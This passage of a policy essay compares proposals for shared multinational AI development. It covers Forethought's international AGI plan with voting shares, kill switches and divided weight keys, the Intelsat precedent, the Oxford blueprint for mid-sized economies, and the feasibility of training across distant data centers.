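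A credible alternative can also be valuable even if nobody ever cuts Europe off, because it weakens any threat to withdraw service. Its value depends on the government's right to use the machines in an emergency. The gigafactory contracts would guarantee public authorities a share of computing time, but for an exceptionally heavy job, such as training a large model, the operator would only have to make its best effort to provide enough machines at once. A government buying the capacity as insurance would need a firmer promise.

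## Proposals for a shared AI project with data centers in several countries

Europe's gigafactories are meant to protect European governments against losing access to AI that others control. Some researchers worry about a larger danger, that one government could end up controlling AI far more capable than any person. They propose that several countries develop the most advanced AI together and divide its data centers among themselves, so that no host can simply take it over.

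The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a January 2026 note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It would eventually build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human ability.

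The author calls the plan tentative, expects many details to be wrong and doesn't intend to develop it further. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author is more hesitant than in the first draft. The footnote says that AI may speed up its own development less dramatically than the author once thought, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what people want.

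### How the plan would work

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips. Taiwan is also essential, but the author leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

The project would hire one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. That is about twice as many as were used to train Grok 4, which was the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in 2025. Non-members that respect the limit would receive a share of the profits, access to the models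 and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break it would lose all AI-related trade.

Votes depend on how much of the project each country owns:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries that respect the limit | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies, which get no votes | 23% |

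The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding members, so any four founding members could block them.

The draft treaty attached to the note keeps only the two-thirds vote, so the United States could reach two thirds with the support of later investors, without any other founding member. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, and the United States could make even the major decisions alone.

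A government could also ignore the votes and seize the machines. The plan has physical safeguards against this, aimed mainly at the United States:

- Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
- The leaders of every founding member could use a kill switch to shut the data centers down.
- The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding members, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

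Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing for the last of these. Suppose the secret key is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each country a different point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two countries can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. One country alone cannot work out the key, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require six of nine shares, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

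### Why share control at all

If AI could do the work of AI researchers, the country with the best system might improve it so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Its leaders might also need fewer people to stay in power. Soldiers, officials and taxpayers can refuse to cooperate with a would-be dictator, but a government that runs on AI depends on them much less.

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a group of democracies to resist dictatorship better than one democracy would. First, each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. Second, few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a majority of them is less likely to want it than any one leader.

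The plan would also concentrate power by giving the project a near-monopoly on the most advanced AI. The author wants the near-monopoly so that the project can slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. But it would also remove the competition that now keeps any one company from dominating. Concentration of power is one of the author's main hesitations about the plan, and well-regulated private companies might carry less of that risk.

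### The Intelsat precedent

The plan copies Intelsat, the organization that built the first global communications satellite network. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to own the network jointly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from its partners, though for some decisions this dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them.

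Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It later gave up some power by accepting new agreements that capped its votes at 40% from 1973.

Intelsat's satellites, however, were in orbit, beyond the reach of any member's police, and each country owned its own ground stations. An AI data center stands on some country's territory, so the AI project needs kill switches and divided keys, which Intelsat did not need. Armed forces also built separate satellite systems, but AGI would have so many military uses that governments would find it harder to keep those uses out of a shared project.

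### The Oxford blueprint: a project without the superpowers

In a November 2025 blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose a shared AI project for mid-sized economies. They think that these countries will otherwise have to either rely on American or Chinese AI, whose owners could restrict it, or use less AI and fall behind. By pooling computing capacity, researchers and data, the countries could train competitive models of their own.

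| | Forethought | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and eight allies at first | Mid-sized economies, without the United States or China |
| Main aim | Keep any one country from controlling superintelligence | Keep members from depending on the superpowers |
| Data centers | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | A few core sites, fewer than the number of members |
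| Outside projects | Members ban the largest | Continue as before |
| Main dependence | American consent | American chips |

Under the blueprint, the chips would still be American for now. Members would also rent some capacity at first, but the blueprint calls for them to reduce their use of machines that are in other countries or belong to foreign companies.

Money is a harder problem. The blueprint projects that the leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028 and the leading training run $6.6 billion, though it warns that the method behind these figures is unreliable. The roughly €30 billion planned for all seven gigafactories would pay for fewer than two such clusters, and companies run several projects at a time. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the members needn't match that spending if they bet on new methods, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral,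 whose models came close to the best ones for much less money. They had expected five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which in total is more than twice as many chips as the EU now requires from all seven in their first phase.

### Training one model in several places

Both projects would need to use distant data centers together. During training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then average their results and all update the model before starting the next batch. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part of the process leaves all the other chips idle.

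The usual way to train a model across several sites is to give each one a complete copy of the model and a share of every batch. At the end of each batch, the sites exchange a correction for every weight. With a trillion weights at 16 bits each, that is 16,000 gigabits. If a batch takes five seconds and the exchange should take no more than a quarter of a second, the connection has to carry 64,000 gigabits a second. That is somewhat more than a pair of fibers carries in Epoch AI's network design, and a large company can afford it.

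Google's researchers developed DiLoCo, a method that lets sites exchange much less data. Each site trains its own copy for up to 500 batches, then sends only the total change in its weights. The sites can also round each number to 4 bits and send it in the background while they work on the next batches. In the same example, there would then be about 42 minutes to send 4,000 gigabits. This requires 1.6 gigabits a second, which an ordinary business internet connection can carry.

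The copies drift apart between exchanges, however, and the model learns less from the same work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A nine-country project that trained this way might waste a third of its computing capacity. It could avoid much of this waste by building a fast private network, as American companies do.

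Much of the computing for new models now goes into having the model attempt problems and learn from its graded answers. That work is easier to divide among distant sites, because they can produce answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

### What companies and researchers have run

According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center, but neither company has published the distances between its data centers. Nvidia tested a 340-billion-weight model across two sites 1,000 km apart in May 2025.

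Microsoft has built the largest link made for this purpose, connecting AI data centers near Atlanta and in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, and Microsoft finished its first Wisconsin data center by June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a private fiber network between its AI sites and explains that the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single site.

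Microsoft hasn't named a model that it or a customer trained on both sites at once. OpenAI, which uses Microsoft's sites, trained GPT-5.5 at its own campus in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. The linked sites show that Microsoft thinks training across 1,100 km is worth paying for, but not yet how well it works.

The published experiments are smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than the conventional method would have been over the same connections. In a separate test, models trained this way averaged 64.1% across several benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. When the researchers switched off whole groups of chips, the others kept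 training, and the missing groups rejoined later.

The experiment closest to a multinational project went less well. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, trained a small model on public supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. The model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained only in the Netherlands. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A two-site run took almost 20 hours, compared with less than six for the single site. Sending the weights took a small share of the time when the sites exchanged them rarely. A bigger obstacle was that the sites had different chips, and without adjustment the faster site sat idle for 75% of each round.

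| Run | Weights | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 340 billion | Two sites, 1,000 km apart | Test run |
| Covenant AI, 2025 | 72 billion | Many contributors over the internet | Still in training in December 2025 |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | Over 20 times faster than the conventional method |
| Palanciyan and colleagues, 2026 | 0.6 billion | Netherlands, Finland, United States | Slower and worse than one site |

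Long-distance connections don't need to be perfect. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber and found that a small model lost little quality when a site missed 2% of the exchanges. But errors in a few critical bits, which set the scale for a whole block of numbers, ended a run. A member that wanted to sabotage the project might need to corrupt very little data, so each site would have to check what it receives.

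Training one model in several countries therefore looks possible, but nobody has shown it at the scale of the best models. The project could avoid the problem by training each model at one site and using the others for experiments and for running finished models, but then only the host of the training site would have the newest weights.

### Slower decisions and American reluctance

A government project is likely to be slower than a company, and a project run by nine governments is likely to be slower still. Forethought warns that such a project could fall behind competitors or make mistakes serious enough for people to lose control of the AI. To reduce these risks, it proposes starting with a small group and letting the United States decide most matters alone. Intelsat took five years to reach global coverage, but AI companies now release new models within months. The EU announced its gigafactories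 almost two years ago and still has not chosen any winners, which is a discouraging precedent.

The blueprint proposes to give appointed managers freedom in daily operations under government supervision, which could speed up ordinary decisions. But deciding whether to release a dangerous model is supposed to be slow, and the members can't delegate that decision without defeating the project's purpose.

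American consent is a bigger obstacle. The United States has the most compute and the leading companies, so why would it let eight other governments switch off its data centers? In the newsletter version, the author concedes that it might well refuse. Forethought offers these reasons to accept:

- Partners would share the cost, and talented foreigners and skeptical Americans might be more willing to work for a joint project.
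- The United States would be first in line for the most advanced chips, and the project could persuade the chip industry to expand production.
- The allies could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets or build a rival project.

The strength of these incentives depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity did, sharing the cost is attractive but hardly worth accepting a foreign kill switch. If they expect it to give one country a lasting lead over all others, cost barely matters, but the allies would have much more reason to carry out their threats. The author thinks governments are more likely to create the project in the second case, but considers that case less likely. Some of the threats, such as military strikes on data centers, could start the kind of conflict that the project should prevent.

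### Are a few large sites easier to inspect?

Some researchers would rather keep advanced AI in a few big data centers, because inspectors can find them and governments can shut them down. Kryś and colleagues warn that training across many sites makes both harder. A developer could also split one large run into several small jobs at different cloud companies, so that each stays below the size that triggers government scrutiny. The DiLoCo training method makes this easier because the jobs rarely need to communicate. The volunteers who trained the 10-billion-weight INTELLECT-1 model on three continents exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

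This objection is weak when applied to the project's own sites, because the members would know where they are and a campus with hundreds of megawatts of servers is hard to hide. Epoch AI's public map already covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute with only 86 sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that fears about spreading out training are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own the data centers.

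The objection is stronger against the ban on outside training, which the project needs for its monopoly. Members would have to detect forbidden runs anywhere, including runs divided among small sites. The largest models that volunteers have trained over the internet so far took up to about 6 × 10²³ calculations, less than 1/1,600 of the limit. Epoch AI found that the computation used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the limit around the middle of 2028, but only if volunteers supplied computing capacity on the scale of the Bitcoin network. A project as large as Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing effort so far, could reach only about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A secretive government or cloud company with its own chips is a more serious worry.

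Spreading the sites could also help with inspection. If all of them were in the United States, the other members would have to ask for access. With sites in their own countries, their engineers could examine the chips, the software and a working copy of the model.

### Could a host ignore the kill switch?

A host government could defeat a kill switch that relies on a signal by cutting the cable, then post guards at the door and keep the machines running. The designers could instead make the chips stop unless they regularly receive permission from the other members, so that cutting the cable would shut the site down. But a host with physical control would have time to replace the locking equipment or the software. Abecassis and colleagues note that better hardware security could one day make it much harder for whoever runs a data center to misuse physical access. Until then, a lock can delay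 misuse but can't guarantee that it will be prevented.

A switch that any one leader could use would also be dangerous. If each of nine leaders had a 1% chance per year of using it by mistake or as a threat, the chance that at least one did would be almost 9% a year. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce that risk, but would also make it easier for a host country to act before they agreed.

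The newsletter version suggests an alternative that Americans might find easier to accept. Each founding member would own some of the chips and could destroy its own at any time. No foreign leader could interfere with an American site, and no host would need to obey a foreign signal. But the remaining sites could keep running, as Google's experiment showed, so a member could only reduce the project's capacity, not stop it.

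Dividing the weights has a similar gap, because it protects a stored model but chips normally need decrypted weights to train or run one. In the usual method, every site has a complete copy during training, which gives thieves more places to try and lets any host seize the newest model. The project could instead put different parts of the model in different countries, so that no site ever holds all of it. The startup Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-weight model divided like this. Nobody has shown that it works for the largest models, and the sites would have to exchange data constantly.

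### What half of the data centers would be worth

If the United States took over its half of the project just after the members built AGI, the partners would destroy or disconnect theirs. The United States would then have half as many chips to train the next model or run the current one. The world's AI compute has recently doubled about every nine months, so the loss would set the United States back by roughly that long. The partners could use that time to negotiate or catch up, but the delay wouldn't undo the seizure.

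Even half of a large project is a lot of computing capacity. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site alone could repeat GPT-4's training run 23 times a month.

The setback would be much smaller if most American chips were outside the project. Suppose the project had 10% of the world's AI compute, split evenly between the United States and its partners, and the United States hosted 75% of the world total, including its half of the project. If it left, it would lose the use of the partners' 5% and keep its own 75%, so its capacity would shrink by about 6%. Placing half of the project's data centers in partner countries therefore restrains the United States only if the project holds most of the world's advanced chips, or if something else stops American companies from training on their own.

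The partners would have other ways to hold the United States back. Eight of the nine key holders would be outside the United States, and six are enough to decrypt the weights. If the United States left, the partners could keep running the latest stored model on their own half of the computing capacity without its permission. This gives them more power than their 15% of the votes suggests, but only if they have data centers of their own. It is also a reason for an American president to reject the plan.

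The partners' control over chipmaking could matter even more over time. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that factories need for advanced chips. Cutting off the supply of these machines wouldn't stop existing data centers or quickly stop chip production, but it would make production harder to expand. The allies already have this power and could use it without joining a project or hosting any servers.
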